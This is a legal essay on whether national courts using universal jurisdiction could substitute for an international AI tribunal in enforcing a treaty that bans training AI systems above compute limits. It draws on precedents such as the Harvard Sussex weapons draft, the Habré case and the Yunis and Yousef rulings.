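# Universal jurisdiction in national courts as a substitute for an international AI tribunal

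## What universal jurisdiction is and why it is considered for AI

Universal jurisdiction is a state's power to try a person for a crime that has no link to that state through place, offender or victim. In 2015 and 2016, for example, British prosecutors tried Kumar Lama, a colonel in the Nepalese army, in London on two charges of torturing Nepali prisoners at a barracks in Nepal. They could do so because a 1988 British statute lets British courts try torture wherever it happens and whoever commits it. Hovell and Malagodi (2024), in *Universal Jurisdiction*, recount that on the ninth day a juror sent the judge a note asking what "universal jurisdiction" meant. The jury acquitted Lama on one charge and could not agree on the other.

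Universal jurisdiction comes up in debates about AI because of proposals for a treaty that would ban training AI systems beyond some limit. If breaking the limit were a crime, no international court would have the power to try offenders. But if the treaty created an AI development crime, meaning building or training an AI system in breach of the limit, the national courts of any member state could, in principle, try an offender found on its territory, much as German courts have tried Syrian officials for torture in Syria.

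### The ordinary bases of jurisdiction

Criminal courts normally need some link to the crime. If a Dane kills a Norwegian in Lisbon, Portugal may try the killer because the crime happened on Portuguese soil. This territorial jurisdiction covers crimes of every kind by people of any nationality. Denmark may try the killer as a Danish national, and Norway may claim the case because the victim was Norwegian. Both are forms of nationality jurisdiction. Lawyers call the form based on the victim's nationality passive personality, and international law allows it at least for serious offences against the person. Under the protective principle, a state may also try foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its vital interests, such as forging its currency.

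The Council of the European Union's *AU-EU Expert Report on the Principle of Universal Jurisdiction* (2009) defines universal jurisdiction as jurisdiction over a crime when none of the other bases applies. Six independent experts wrote the report after African governments complained that European courts were abusing the power. It adds that international law sets no order of priority among the bases, so a state with universal jurisdiction over a crime has no general duty to defer to the state where the crime took place.

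If the crime is a prohibited training run instead of a killing, the state that hosts the data centre has territorial jurisdiction, and the engineers' home states have nationality jurisdiction. These states are the natural prosecutors because the evidence and suspects are close at hand, but they are also the states most likely to have licensed, financed or ordered the run. Passive personality jurisdiction does not apply until someone has been harmed. The protective principle looks more promising, since a government that thinks a foreign AI project endangers its survival has a more serious complaint than one whose currency is being counterfeited. But each government would then judge its own danger, and a court would have to stretch the principle far beyond counterfeiting. Universal jurisdiction attracts interest because it requires none of these links between the crime and the prosecuting state.

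### What custom permits and what treaties require

One of the two legal sources of universal jurisdiction is customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states do in the belief that the law allows or requires it. The experts found that states generally accept that custom permits universal jurisdiction over piracy, genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture. Custom does not require states to use this power.

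Even that short list has had eminent opponents. In 2002 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled against a Belgian arrest warrant for the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It based its decision on the minister's immunity and did not rule on universal jurisdiction. The court's president addressed the question in *Separate Opinion of President Guillaume* (Guillaume, 2002). He maintained that piracy is the only true case of universal jurisdiction in international law, and that it is one because pirates act on the high seas, outside the territory of any state.

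State practice is now broader than that. More than 75 percent of UN members let their courts use universal jurisdiction over at least one of the four core crimes (war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and torture), according to the US Federal Judicial Center's *Universal Jurisdiction*, which also reports 27 convictions in 2024. But states have not agreed on the limits of universal jurisdiction. It has been on the General Assembly's agenda since 2009, as the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 81st session* records, and for the session that opened in September 2026 the Assembly asked a working group to consider how it differs from "other related concepts".

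Treaties, by contrast, oblige states to act. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 require every party state to search for people suspected of grave breaches of the laws of war and either bring them before its own courts, whatever their nationality, or hand them over to another party with a valid case.

The more common model dates from the 1970 Hague Convention against aircraft hijacking. Guillaume contrasts it with the 1929 convention on counterfeiting, which required states to punish foreigners for offences abroad only if their own law already recognised such prosecutions. The Hague Convention removed that condition and required each party to give its courts jurisdiction over any hijacker who was present on its territory and whom it did not extradite. Spain proposed the clause, which was controversial even then. The conference adopted it by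 34 votes to 17, with 12 abstentions.

The treaties also impose a duty to prosecute or extradite (in Latin, *aut dedere aut judicare*). A state that finds a suspect on its territory must either pass the case to its own prosecutors or send the suspect to a state that will. The experts rightly distinguished this duty from jurisdiction, though people often confuse the two, because a court must have the power to try a crime before it can be required to use that power. Their report lists sixteen treaties with a jurisdiction clause of this type, covering subjects such as hostage-taking, torture, nuclear material and the financing of terrorism.

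Under these treaties, a state's duty to act against a foreign suspect begins only when the suspect enters its territory. For this reason, some lawyers deny that the arrangement is universal jurisdiction. An African Union report repeats the view that it is "really an obligatory territorial jurisdiction over persons" for acts committed elsewhere.

The design is still the default for new treaties, but it remains in dispute. *Universal Jurisdiction Under the Future Crimes Against Humanity Convention* (Schuetze and Wetzel, 2026) follows the negotiation of a treaty that would apply it to crimes against humanity. Formal talks are due to run until at least 2029, and China has proposed deleting the universal jurisdiction clause. China seems unlikely to accept such a power over AI laboratories if it opposes one for crimes against humanity.

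AI development is not among the crimes subject to universal jurisdiction under customary international law, and no state has prosecuted it, so there is no state practice from which a custom could develop. A treaty is therefore the only realistic source of jurisdiction. National courts substituting for an AI tribunal would rely on a clause like the one in the 1970 Hague Hijacking Convention, which binds only the states that are party to it and applies only once a suspect enters their territory.

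### Whether the usual justifications fit a crime of risk

Universal jurisdiction lets a national court try foreigners for crimes committed abroad against other foreigners, so it needs a justification. The most familiar is that some crimes, such as genocide and torture, are so horrific that whoever commits them becomes an enemy of humanity, and any court may act in humanity's name. Hovell and Malagodi build on this argument. They describe universal jurisdiction trials as a decentralised form of international justice, and they distinguish international crimes from others by an overwhelming consensus that such acts are heinous.

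No comparable consensus exists about training a large neural network. Pearce (2025), in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, looks to the International Criminal Court, the permanent court in The Hague, for ways to enforce an AI treaty. But Pearce concedes that the crimes the court tries may reasonably seem far more heinous than a developer exceeding the permitted limit.

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist McKinnon (2017) makes the most careful case that creating a risk can be grave enough on its own to count as an international crime. The paper proposes a new crime of "postericide", defined as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. McKinnon bases the argument on security, because rights are worth little to people who cannot count on keeping them. Conduct that starts a process capable of wiping out humanity takes that assurance away from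 everyone, including people not yet born, even before it kills anybody.

One obstacle is the philosopher Larry May's theory that a crime harms humanity only if it harms its victims as members of a smaller group, such as a religion or an ethnicity. An extinction risk threatens everyone alike, so it would not meet this requirement. McKinnon replies that the requirement is the weakest part of May's theory and prefers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman's view that widespread violations of basic rights are enough.

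McKinnon admits that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. Domestic law has many such crimes, and drunk driving is the model. The prosecutor only has to prove that the driver's blood alcohol was over a limit, not that the driver would have hit someone. Lawmakers set that limit by looking at how often people die at each level and deciding how much risk to accept. An AI development crime would probably have the same form, with a limit on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) instead of blood alcohol.

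The analogy is weaker here because nobody knows which catastrophes would follow from a given amount of training compute. McKinnon adopts the philosopher Henry Shue's rule for acting without exact probabilities, which requires, among other things, that the mechanism of the loss be well understood. Yet McKinnon places AI among the dangers for which evidence and theory are much thinner than for climate change. Researchers have learned a good deal since 2017, but the gravity of an AI development crime, unlike that of torture, still depends on a forecast that many informed people reject.

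*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* argues for a narrower crime of "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity. The gravity of this crime is indisputable, but because it requires intent, it would not cover the most likely defendant, a developer who sincerely expects the system to be safe.

The second familiar justification is that no other court will act. In the European Union's *EU Statement* (2025) to the General Assembly's legal committee, its member states called universal jurisdiction exceptional and subsidiary. They would keep it for cases in which the states with closer links are unwilling or unable to prosecute, or the international courts lack jurisdiction. No international court has jurisdiction over AI, but some state always does, because a data centre, unlike a pirate ship, always stands on a state's territory. If that state bans the training run and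 prosecutes, foreign courts are not needed. If it backs the run, the justification applies, but a foreign prosecutor would be challenging a government's policy.

An older justification suits AI better. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius found it intolerable that a foreign criminal should live in peace in a country of refuge, and Guillaume saw the treaties since 1970 as a revival of Grotius's scheme. The parties agree that certain conduct threatens them all and that none of them will shelter the people who engage in it. This justification does not require the offender to be an enemy of humanity. Guillaume's list of such treaties includes those on drug trafficking and on the protection of nuclear material, where much of the harm governments fear has yet to happen.

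Pearce worries about a similar problem in AI, a "Lax AI Regulation Loophole" that would let a company break the rules in one country and enjoy the profits in another. A duty to prosecute or extradite would close part of that loophole, at least for individuals who travel. But the refuge argument depends on agreement between states, so it is weakest against people whose states never agreed.

The judge and scholar James Crawford thought that the search for a coherent theory of universal jurisdiction was futile and that states may simply extend it case by case. Hovell and Malagodi quote his opinion but reject it. If Crawford was right, an AI treaty would depend more on states agreeing to sign it than on a theory to justify it.

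### The law on AI in December 2026

As of December 2026, no treaty makes AI development a crime, and no AI tribunal exists. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction only over genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. According to Pearce's survey, most international measures on AI set out general principles and recommendations. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which bans certain systems, with fines of up to 35 million euros for violations.

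Stricter texts exist only as proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for a halt, would require states to forbid training above a set threshold. *Article I* of the model treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require them to prohibit and prevent any development of superintelligence.

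Governments have asked for much less than a court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a "possible" international oversight body. They did not commit to creating even that body. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination that leaders made at the UN that week, but wanted practical solutions. The international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, called on their own profession to work urgently on regulation.

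International talks on governing AI made little progress in the autumn. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of AI safety negotiations has brought no progress", 2026) cited the AI100 project's view that rules are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. Ten days later, talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, a narrower and older subject, ended with a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). On December 3, Karoum's *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture* (2026) described AI as outpacing the institutions meant to govern it.

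### What a national court would need

Before a national court could substitute for an international AI tribunal, states would have to agree by treaty on an offence, defined precisely enough for a developer to know whether a training run is lawful before starting it. The court would need jurisdiction over the accused, who may come from a state that rejected the treaty. It would also need the accused in custody, and a treaty cannot make a chief executive travel through a country that would arrest them.

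The court would then need proof. Lama's solicitor blamed the troubles of the London trial on most of the evidence and witnesses being in Nepal, and a government hiding a training run would be even less helpful. Finally, the court's own government would have to be willing to pay for the case and accept the anger of the defendant's home state.

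## Writing the crime and the duty to prosecute into a treaty

The closest precedent for an AI development crime is a draft treaty on biological and chemical weapons that no government signed. The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic group led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and the arms control scholar Julian Robinson, began work on it in 1996. The draft made it a crime to knowingly develop such a weapon, even if nobody used it, and its sponsors wanted member states to prosecute or extradite any developer who entered their territory. National courts would need roughly the same treaty, with a prohibited AI system in place of the weapon.

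### The gap in the weapons treaties

Two treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, but both impose duties mainly on governments. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each party to prohibit on its own territory whatever the treaty forbids states to do. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further by requiring each party to pass criminal laws and apply them to its own nationals anywhere in the world. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Meselson and Robinson, 2004) points out that neither treaty obliges a party to try a foreigner for a crime committed abroad, and neither deals with extradition.

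Suppose a scientist directs the production of a biological weapon in a country whose government ignores it, and then goes on holiday in another country. The second country would generally have no law to apply, because the crime took place elsewhere and the scientist is not one of its nationals.

Later agreements left most of this gap open. The 1998 convention on terrorist bombings exempts military forces on official duty, and the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court covers only the use of poisonous weapons in war. Neither treaty covers the development of weapons. In 2004 the UN Security Council, in Resolution 1540, told all states to outlaw the possession of such weapons by terrorists and other private actors. But the *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, an unfinished guide to the Harvard Sussex text that cites figures from 2008, notes that the resolution has no rules on jurisdiction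 or extradition and does not apply to officials.

### The offence and its defences

Article I of the Harvard Sussex draft covers developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring and using the weapons. It also covers building a plant to make them, ordering or helping others to do any of this, and threatening to use them. The definition of a weapon depends on purpose, as in the two existing treaties. A microbe counts as a weapon if its type or quantity has no peaceful justification. The drafters set no minimum scale, because a minimum would have created what the commentary calls a "safe harbor" for anyone who kept production just below it.

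Under a limit on training compute, prosecutors would not have to prove purpose, and the amount of compute used is easier to prove. But the commentary's objection fully applies to such a limit, because a developer can stop just short of it, and as algorithms improve, a system trained with that much compute becomes more capable.

The drafters had more trouble deciding what the accused must have known. Participants in the *Workshop on International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1998), held in Cambridge, heard that "knowingly" normally requires people to know what they are doing, but not that it is illegal. One participant wanted to keep that meaning because many technicians in weapons programmes had reportedly never heard of the treaties. Another feared that a state would punish people for work that their own country regarded as innocent. The final draft keeps "knowingly"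 but gives a defence to an accused who "reasonably believed" that the convention did not prohibit the conduct.

Both rules would suit AI fairly well. Developers plan training compute in advance, so the people in charge of a run would find it hard to deny knowing its size, though an engineer who tunes one component might not know it. The reasonable-belief defence would cover mistakes about how to count operations or whether the authorities had approved an exemption.

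The draft also rejects the defence that the accused acted in an official capacity, under orders or in accordance with domestic law. Of the seven treaties the drafters used as models, only the 1984 Torture Convention has comparable rules. For an AI developer, a licence from the home government would therefore not in itself be a defence. This rule is hard to reconcile with the reasonable-belief defence, as one workshop participant complained, because an engineer may sincerely trust a government's assurance that a run complies with the treaty. The commentary answers that relying on a superior's orders does not by itself make a belief reasonable, so a court would have to decide how much the engineer should have checked.

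Losing a defence is also different from losing immunity. The drafters did not intend the clause to apply to heads of state or certain other senior officials while they were in office.

### An ambiguity about jurisdiction

Meselson and Robinson described three duties for each party. It had to give its courts jurisdiction over any suspect on its territory, whatever the suspect's nationality and wherever the offence took place. It had to investigate when it received information that a suspect might be in the country. It then had to prosecute or extradite the suspect if the facts warranted doing so.

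The first duty is less certain than this summary suggests. In *Draft Convention*, an exchange of emails with the project's lawyers, Meselson (1998) asked whether the clause on suspects present in a state would bind that state even if it had no other link to the case. James Crawford and the international lawyer John Dugard replied that the draft followed the accepted framework and that going further might lose them the whole convention. They proposed an extra clause requiring states to take jurisdiction over anyone who intentionally *used* the weapons. States could go further for the other offences. Crawford thought this was a useful step with the least risk of "frightening the horses".

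The commentary takes the same cautious position. On its reading, universal jurisdiction is compulsory only for the use of a weapon, and the clause on suspects present in a state adds no new ground of jurisdiction. On this reading, a state that found a foreign scientist who had developed a weapon abroad but not used it would have to prosecute only if it had some other link to the case, such as being the intended target.

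The commentary is hard to reconcile with the clause itself, which applies to every offence in Article I. The clause's wording is close to that of the Torture Convention, which the International Court of Justice later read as requiring universal jurisdiction over torture, but defence lawyers would still cite the commentary.

The ambiguity was tolerable for biological weapons because the worst offence, using them, was clearly covered. With an AI development crime, development is the whole offence, so the jurisdiction clause would have to explicitly cover foreigners who train prohibited systems abroad.

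### Why the draft never became a treaty

The draft seemed to be making progress in 2002. On January 31 the Netherlands presented it to the European Union's working group on public international law, whose delegates agreed to pass it to their governments. In April a British Green Paper, a government consultation document, listed a criminalisation treaty among eleven possible measures against biological weapons. In November the Foreign Office told a parliamentary committee that the government was ready to see the idea taken forward. Meselson and Robinson thought the UN General Assembly's legal committee might agree a text within a year. But the commentary, updated about six years later, mentions no further step by any government.

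We can only infer why the proposed treaty stalled. Walter Krutzsch, who had attended the negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, told Meselson in 1997 that he doubted a new treaty was the best choice. He warned that the two weapons treaties differed so much that merging them would create openings for governments that disliked any disarmament agreement. He also had the impression that states became reluctant to cooperate legally once their own courts and citizens might be involved.

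The draft may also have had a narrower rival. In 2001 the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, published an argument for the draft, *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction*, which warned of a possible effort to criminalise only the use of biological weapons, and only with "lethal intent".

Resolution 1540 probably mattered more than either. After the attacks of September 2001, governments were most afraid of terrorists, and the Security Council could require every state to act against them without negotiating a treaty. Unlike the Harvard Sussex draft, the resolution did not expose governments' own scientists or officials to arrest abroad. After 2004, the draft's supporters had lost their most popular argument.

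AI negotiators could easily avoid the issue in the same way, by requiring each state to police private companies at home and leaving state-backed projects alone. They would also have to choose between a clause in the main treaty and a separate criminal convention. A separate convention would need a second round of political effort, which the Harvard Sussex draft never received. A clause in the main treaty would not need that second round, but any state whose membership is indispensable could insist on removing it.

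### What MIRI's draft agreement leaves out

One existing AI proposal, the draft agreement from the research institute MIRI, is far from this kind of criminal law. Article IV requires each party to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need none.

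The agreement's upper limit on training compute is low. By MIRI's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times that limit. MIRI would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

These limits are precise enough for governments, but they would need revising before a court could convict anyone of breaking them. The head of the agreement's technical body may change the thresholds immediately when delay would be dangerous, and the change lasts thirty days unless the member states' Executive Council extends it. A lawful run could become prohibited while under way. A basic principle of criminal law forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them, and participants in the Cambridge workshop worried about shifting weapons definitions for the same reason. An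 AI offence could avoid the problem by applying the threshold in force when the run began and adding a separate duty to stop after official notice.

Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. That may be a sensible rule when one government accuses another, but it is a poor one for a criminal trial, where the prosecution should have to prove intent. An offence of knowingly exceeding the limits would not need the presumption.

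Article IX requires each party to penalise "domestic researchers and organizations" for restricted research, such as work on much more efficient training methods or better AI chips. This penalty clause does not mention the training ban in Article IV. Under Article IV, a party must prohibit large training runs and not permit them within its jurisdiction, but it may choose the means, so cancelling a company's licence might be enough.

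The agreement has no criminal provisions for foreigners who offend abroad, so it has no clause on jurisdiction over them and no rules on extradition. MIRI does consider research split between countries, as when a company in one state hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. It would make each state responsible for stopping the activity within its own borders, which fails if one of them refuses.

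Article XII permits "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, against a state that refuses. Milder measures such as sanctions and visa bans would normally come first. A visa ban would hinder prosecution by keeping suspects out of the countries that could arrest them.

In a footnote, MIRI suggests that parties might explore extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks superintelligence at the expense of the world's people. That crime would have the same gap as the proposed crime of omnicide, since it also depends on intent. The agreement goes no further on jurisdiction over foreigners than the Biological Weapons Convention did in 1972.

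### The clauses to add

The best current template is the planned convention on crimes against humanity. The International Law Commission's *Crimes against humanity* (2019) contains the draft articles that states are now negotiating. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, designed them to work through national laws and cooperation between states. It called this relationship "horizontal", in contrast to the "vertical" one between the International Criminal Court and its members. An AI treaty without a tribunal would need the same horizontal structure.

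| Clause needed | Crimes against humanity draft | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A crime in national law | Article 6 | Penalties for restricted research only |
| Jurisdiction over crimes on a party's territory or by its nationals | Article 7(1) | A general duty to prohibit large runs |
| Jurisdiction over any suspect present | Article 7(2) | None |
| Custody and a first inquiry | Article 9 | None |
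| Duty to prosecute or extradite | Article 10 | None |
| Extradition rules | Article 13 | None |
| Settlement of disputes | Article 15 | Decision by the Executive Council |

The central provisions of an AI treaty might read as follows:

> 1. A person commits an offence by knowingly conducting, ordering or financing a training run above the Strict Threshold without authorisation under this Agreement.
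>
> 2. Each Party shall give its courts jurisdiction over this offence whenever a suspect is on its territory, regardless of the suspect's nationality, where the run took place, or whether another state has requested extradition.
>
> 3. A Party that does not extradite the suspect shall send the case to its prosecutors, who shall treat it like any other grave crime.

Paragraph 2 is deliberately blunter than its model, Article 7(2), which requires jurisdiction when a suspect is present and the state "does not extradite" that person. Similar words in the Harvard Sussex draft led to an argument that the duty arose only after another state had asked for extradition. That reading would leave the suspect free if no other state asked, which is likely when the suspect's own government supported the training run. Paragraph 2 does not settle the separate dispute over whether a party may apply the law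 to nationals of non-party states.

The third paragraph creates a weaker duty than it seems to. Under Article 10, a state must submit the case to its authorities "for the purpose of prosecution", but the prosecutors then decide as they would for any other grave offence, and may drop the case for lack of evidence. No treaty of this type guarantees a trial, and one that did would require prosecutors to bring cases they expected to lose.

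An AI treaty would also benefit from two less prominent extradition rules. States often extradite only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, so a single treaty definition removes an easy excuse for refusal. Article 13 also prevents a state from refusing a request merely because it regards the offence as political. This rule would matter for AI because a government that had backed a training run would almost certainly call the prosecution of its engineers political.

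The Harvard Sussex list also includes building or keeping a facility intended for producing the weapons. The AI equivalent would be keeping an undeclared cluster of chips, and MIRI's Article V already requires parties to place every cluster larger than 16 H100s, a standard high-end AI chip, in declared and monitored facilities. Prosecutors could bring that charge before a training run reached the limit, or even started.

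TRIAL International's *Towards a Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of Crimes against Humanity* (2024) calls the power in Article 7(2) of the template "conditional universal jurisdiction" because it depends on the suspect's presence. The template may change, as Switzerland has proposed a paragraph that would expressly recognise the role of national courts and refer to universal jurisdiction.

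In the UN General Assembly's Sixth Committee, Indonesia welcomed Article 7 but wanted the states that have jurisdiction over the crimes to keep primary responsibility. If an AI treaty copied that preference without conditions, the state hosting an illegal run could claim the case and then let it lapse. Other proposals would add a body to monitor compliance, which the Commission had chosen to omit, according to ABILA (2026), a compilation of suggested changes by the American Branch of the International Law Association.

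### What happened when Senegal ignored the duty

The case of Hissène Habré shows that a state can evade a well-drafted clause for years. Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, and a Chadian commission of inquiry later estimated that his government had killed 40,000 people. After his overthrow he settled in Senegal. The Torture Convention, which had bound Senegal since 1987, required it to prosecute or extradite him.

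Victims filed a complaint in Dakar, Senegal, in January 2000, and an investigating judge charged Habré within days. The case collapsed in 2001, when Senegal's highest criminal court ruled that Senegalese courts had no jurisdiction over torture committed abroad by a foreigner. Parliament had never passed the law the convention required. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if its members ratified it without amending their criminal codes.

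Belgium, where other victims had filed complaints, issued an arrest warrant in 2005 and asked for Habré's extradition. A Dakar court held that it could not rule on the request because he was a former head of state. Senegal then took the matter to the African Union, which asked Senegal in 2006 to try Habré itself. Senegal changed its law in 2007 but insisted that foreign donors pay for the trial first. In 2009 Belgium sued Senegal before the International Court of Justice.

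In *Belgium v. Senegal*, decided on July 20, 2012, the court found that Senegal had broken the Torture Convention twice, by failing to hold a prompt preliminary inquiry and by failing to send the case to its prosecutors. It held that neither a shortage of money nor the referral to the African Union excused the delay. The court ordered Senegal to submit the case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite Habré. It explained that extradition is an option under the convention, while prosecution is an obligation, and a state that breaches it is responsible for a wrongful act.

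The court also held that every party to the convention has an interest in the others' compliance, so Belgium could sue without proving any special injury. Under an AI treaty with a similar clause, a small country with no AI industry could sue a state that sheltered a developer. The court limited the duty to prosecute to acts committed after the convention took effect for Senegal. By the same logic, an AI treaty would not oblige states to prosecute anyone for training a model before the treaty took effect.

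Senegal acted quickly after the judgment, though its election of a new president, Macky Sall, in the spring of 2012 also played a part. In August 2012 it agreed with the African Union to set up special chambers within the Senegalese courts. Foreign donors paid most of the cost, and judges from other African countries presided. The chambers convicted Habré of crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture in May 2016 and sentenced him to life in prison. An appeal court upheld the sentence in 2017.

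Universal jurisdiction therefore did work against Habré, but the court that convicted him was partly international, and the conviction came more than sixteen years after the first complaint. His case was also easier than an AI prosecution is likely to be, because he had lost power and Chad had waived his immunity in 2002. Even with those advantages, the lawsuit between Belgium and Senegal took more than three years, which is probably much longer than a prohibited training run would take.

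Belgium could sue only because the Torture Convention lets a party take an unresolved dispute to the International Court of Justice if the two sides cannot agree on arbitration within six months. The Harvard Sussex draft has a similar clause in Article XIV, but MIRI's agreement has none. Its Article XI sends disputes to the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China and act only by consensus. Either country could block a finding that it was sheltering a suspect.

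## Whether the law reaches people from states outside the treaty

Suppose Germany joins an AI treaty and writes its training limit into German criminal law, while the United States stays out. An American engineer trains a model above the limit in Texas, where doing so is legal, and a year later changes planes in Frankfurt. The treaty obliges Germany to prosecute or extradite any suspect on its territory. But the United States never agreed that German courts could try Americans for what they do in Texas, and lawyers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether a treaty can give courts that power without the consent of the suspect's home country.

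### A bargain among the parties

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that governs how other treaties work, provides that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent. On a strict view, this rule also limits jurisdiction. When states agree that each may try the others' nationals for a new crime, each gives up its right to object to such trials, but a state outside the treaty keeps that right.

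*High Crimes and Misconceptions* (Morris, 2001) gives the fullest statement of this view. It addresses a dispute about the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty allows it to try some nationals of non-party states. The United States objected, and the court's defenders answered that the treaties on hijacking and hostage-taking already let national courts do the same. Morris disputes that reading of the treaties and argues that a treaty can only propose universal jurisdiction, not create it. Other states may accept the proposal by joining the treaty or by staying silent when a prosecution happens, or reject it by protesting. If a state protests, the prosecuting state cannot rely on the treaty and must show that its claim fits the general principles of jurisdiction.

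Morris tests whether a treaty can reach people from states outside it by imagining one that creates universal jurisdiction over larceny. States outside the treaty would immediately object to foreign courts trying thefts committed in their territory, and their objections would succeed. The terrorism treaties met less resistance because they covered serious crimes that concern every state wherever they happen, and that states can hardly control without cooperating.

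An AI development crime looks more like hijacking than theft on those criteria, because a dangerous system could harm people in every country and a company can move its training runs abroad. But hardly any government defended hijacking as lawful, whereas a government that had licensed a training run would protest as soon as Germany made the arrest.

Such a case would also be the kind that worried Morris most, in which the trial of an individual is really a dispute between two governments over an official policy. Morris found national courts less troubling than an international one in these cases, because the home state can still bargain with the state holding its citizen.

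### The reply from the *Lotus* case

Scharf (2001), in *The ICC's Jurisdiction over the Nationals of Non-Party States*, answered Morris in the same journal issue. Scharf, a former counsel to the US State Department's counter-terrorism bureau, thought the American objection rested on confusing a state with its citizens. If Germany tries the engineer, the United States does not have to extradite anyone, supply evidence or pay for anything. The trial affects American interests, but Article 34 covers only obligations.

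This is a convincing reading of Article 34, but it does not show where Germany's power comes from. Scharf quotes Philippe Kirsch, who chaired the conference that adopted the court's treaty, for the principle that travellers are subject to the criminal law of the countries they visit, including law that comes from treaties. That principle explains why an American must obey German law while in Germany, but the engineer did nothing there except wait for a flight.

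To fill the gap, Scharf turns to the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. A French ship had run into a Turkish one on the high seas, killing Turkish citizens. When the French ship reached a Turkish port, Turkey prosecuted the ship's watch officer for manslaughter. France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule allowing the trial, but the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that France had to show that a rule prohibited it. On this reasoning, states are free to act unless international law forbids them. The United States would therefore have to identify a rule that barred the Frankfurt prosecution.

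Morris points out that the judges in *Lotus* split six to six, so the court's president had to break the tie, and that many lawyers attacked the reasoning at the time. Scharf replies that the International Court of Justice reasoned the same way in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, and that the United States relied on *Lotus* when it tried German war criminals.

Morris has a better argument from what the *Lotus* judges did next. After declaring that states are free to act, they took great care to show that Turkey's claim was a form of territorial jurisdiction, because the harm had occurred on a Turkish ship. Governments also cite a recognised basis of jurisdiction when another state challenges a prosecution, rather than relying only on the absence of a prohibition. *Lotus* may still put the burden of argument on the objecting state, but Turkish nationals had died in that case, so it is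 a poor precedent for a state with no link to the crime.

### What the court decided in *Yunis*

Scharf's strongest evidence is that American courts have tried people from non-party states. The leading case began on June 11, 1985, when Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese national, and four other armed men seized a Royal Jordanian airliner in Beirut. They wanted to fly to Tunis and demand that the Arab League remove all Palestinians from Lebanon. After the authorities in Tunis blocked the runway, the hijackers returned to Beirut, released the passengers and blew up the plane.

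The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's case record, *United States of America v. Fawaz Yunis*, describes how FBI agents lured Yunis onto a yacht in 1987 with the promise of a drug deal and arrested him in international waters. His lawyers argued that the hijacked plane had never had any contact with American territory, according to the trial court's opinion (*U.S. v. Yunis*, on vLex), but the court let the case proceed. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, hostage-taking and air piracy, and his longest sentence was thirty years, for hostage-taking.

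Lebanon was a party to the 1970 hijacking convention but not to the 1979 convention against hostage-taking, so only the hostage-taking conviction is a precedent for trying someone from a non-party state. The appeals court upheld that conviction in 1991 because two of the hostages were American. The US statute covers hostage-taking abroad if the victim is a US national, and passive personality jurisdiction would support that even without a treaty. On hijacking, the court said only that it "may well be one of the few crimes" that any state may try.

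### What the court decided in *Yousef*

Ramzi Yousef, one of the World Trade Center bombers, planned to blow up a dozen American airliners over Asia. As a rehearsal, he planted a bomb on a Philippine Airlines flight from Manila to Japan in 1994, killing a Japanese passenger. The plane was not American, its route did not touch the United States, and there was no evidence that any Americans were on board. The trial court held that it could still try Yousef for this bombing under universal jurisdiction, because sabotaging an aircraft is at least as heinous as hijacking one.

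The federal appeals court in New York rejected that reasoning in 2003. Its opinion, available on Justia, limits universal jurisdiction under customary international law to crimes that the whole community of nations condemns and that by their nature happen either outside any state or where no state can punish them. The court accepted piracy, war crimes and crimes against humanity, but not terrorism, which states could not define. It also held that judges may not extend the list by analogy.

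An AI development crime would fail the first condition. It would probably fail the second too, because data centres are in functioning states. The court's examples for the second condition were the high seas and the chaos of war, not a government that would not punish a training run it had ordered.

The court still upheld Yousef's conviction on other grounds: an American statute, the protective principle, and the 1971 Montreal Convention against aircraft sabotage, which obliged the United States to prosecute him if it did not extradite him. The judges described jurisdiction under the convention as an agreement among its parties and "not a species of universal jurisdiction", which is close to Morris's view. They cited Scharf's *Application of Treaty-Based Universal Jurisdiction to the Nationals of Non-Party States* (2001) for its list of similar treaties, but did not adopt its conclusion that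 such jurisdiction extends to people from non-party states. Their reasoning did not depend on whether Yousef's own state had joined the convention, so the case does not settle the position of the engineer in Frankfurt.

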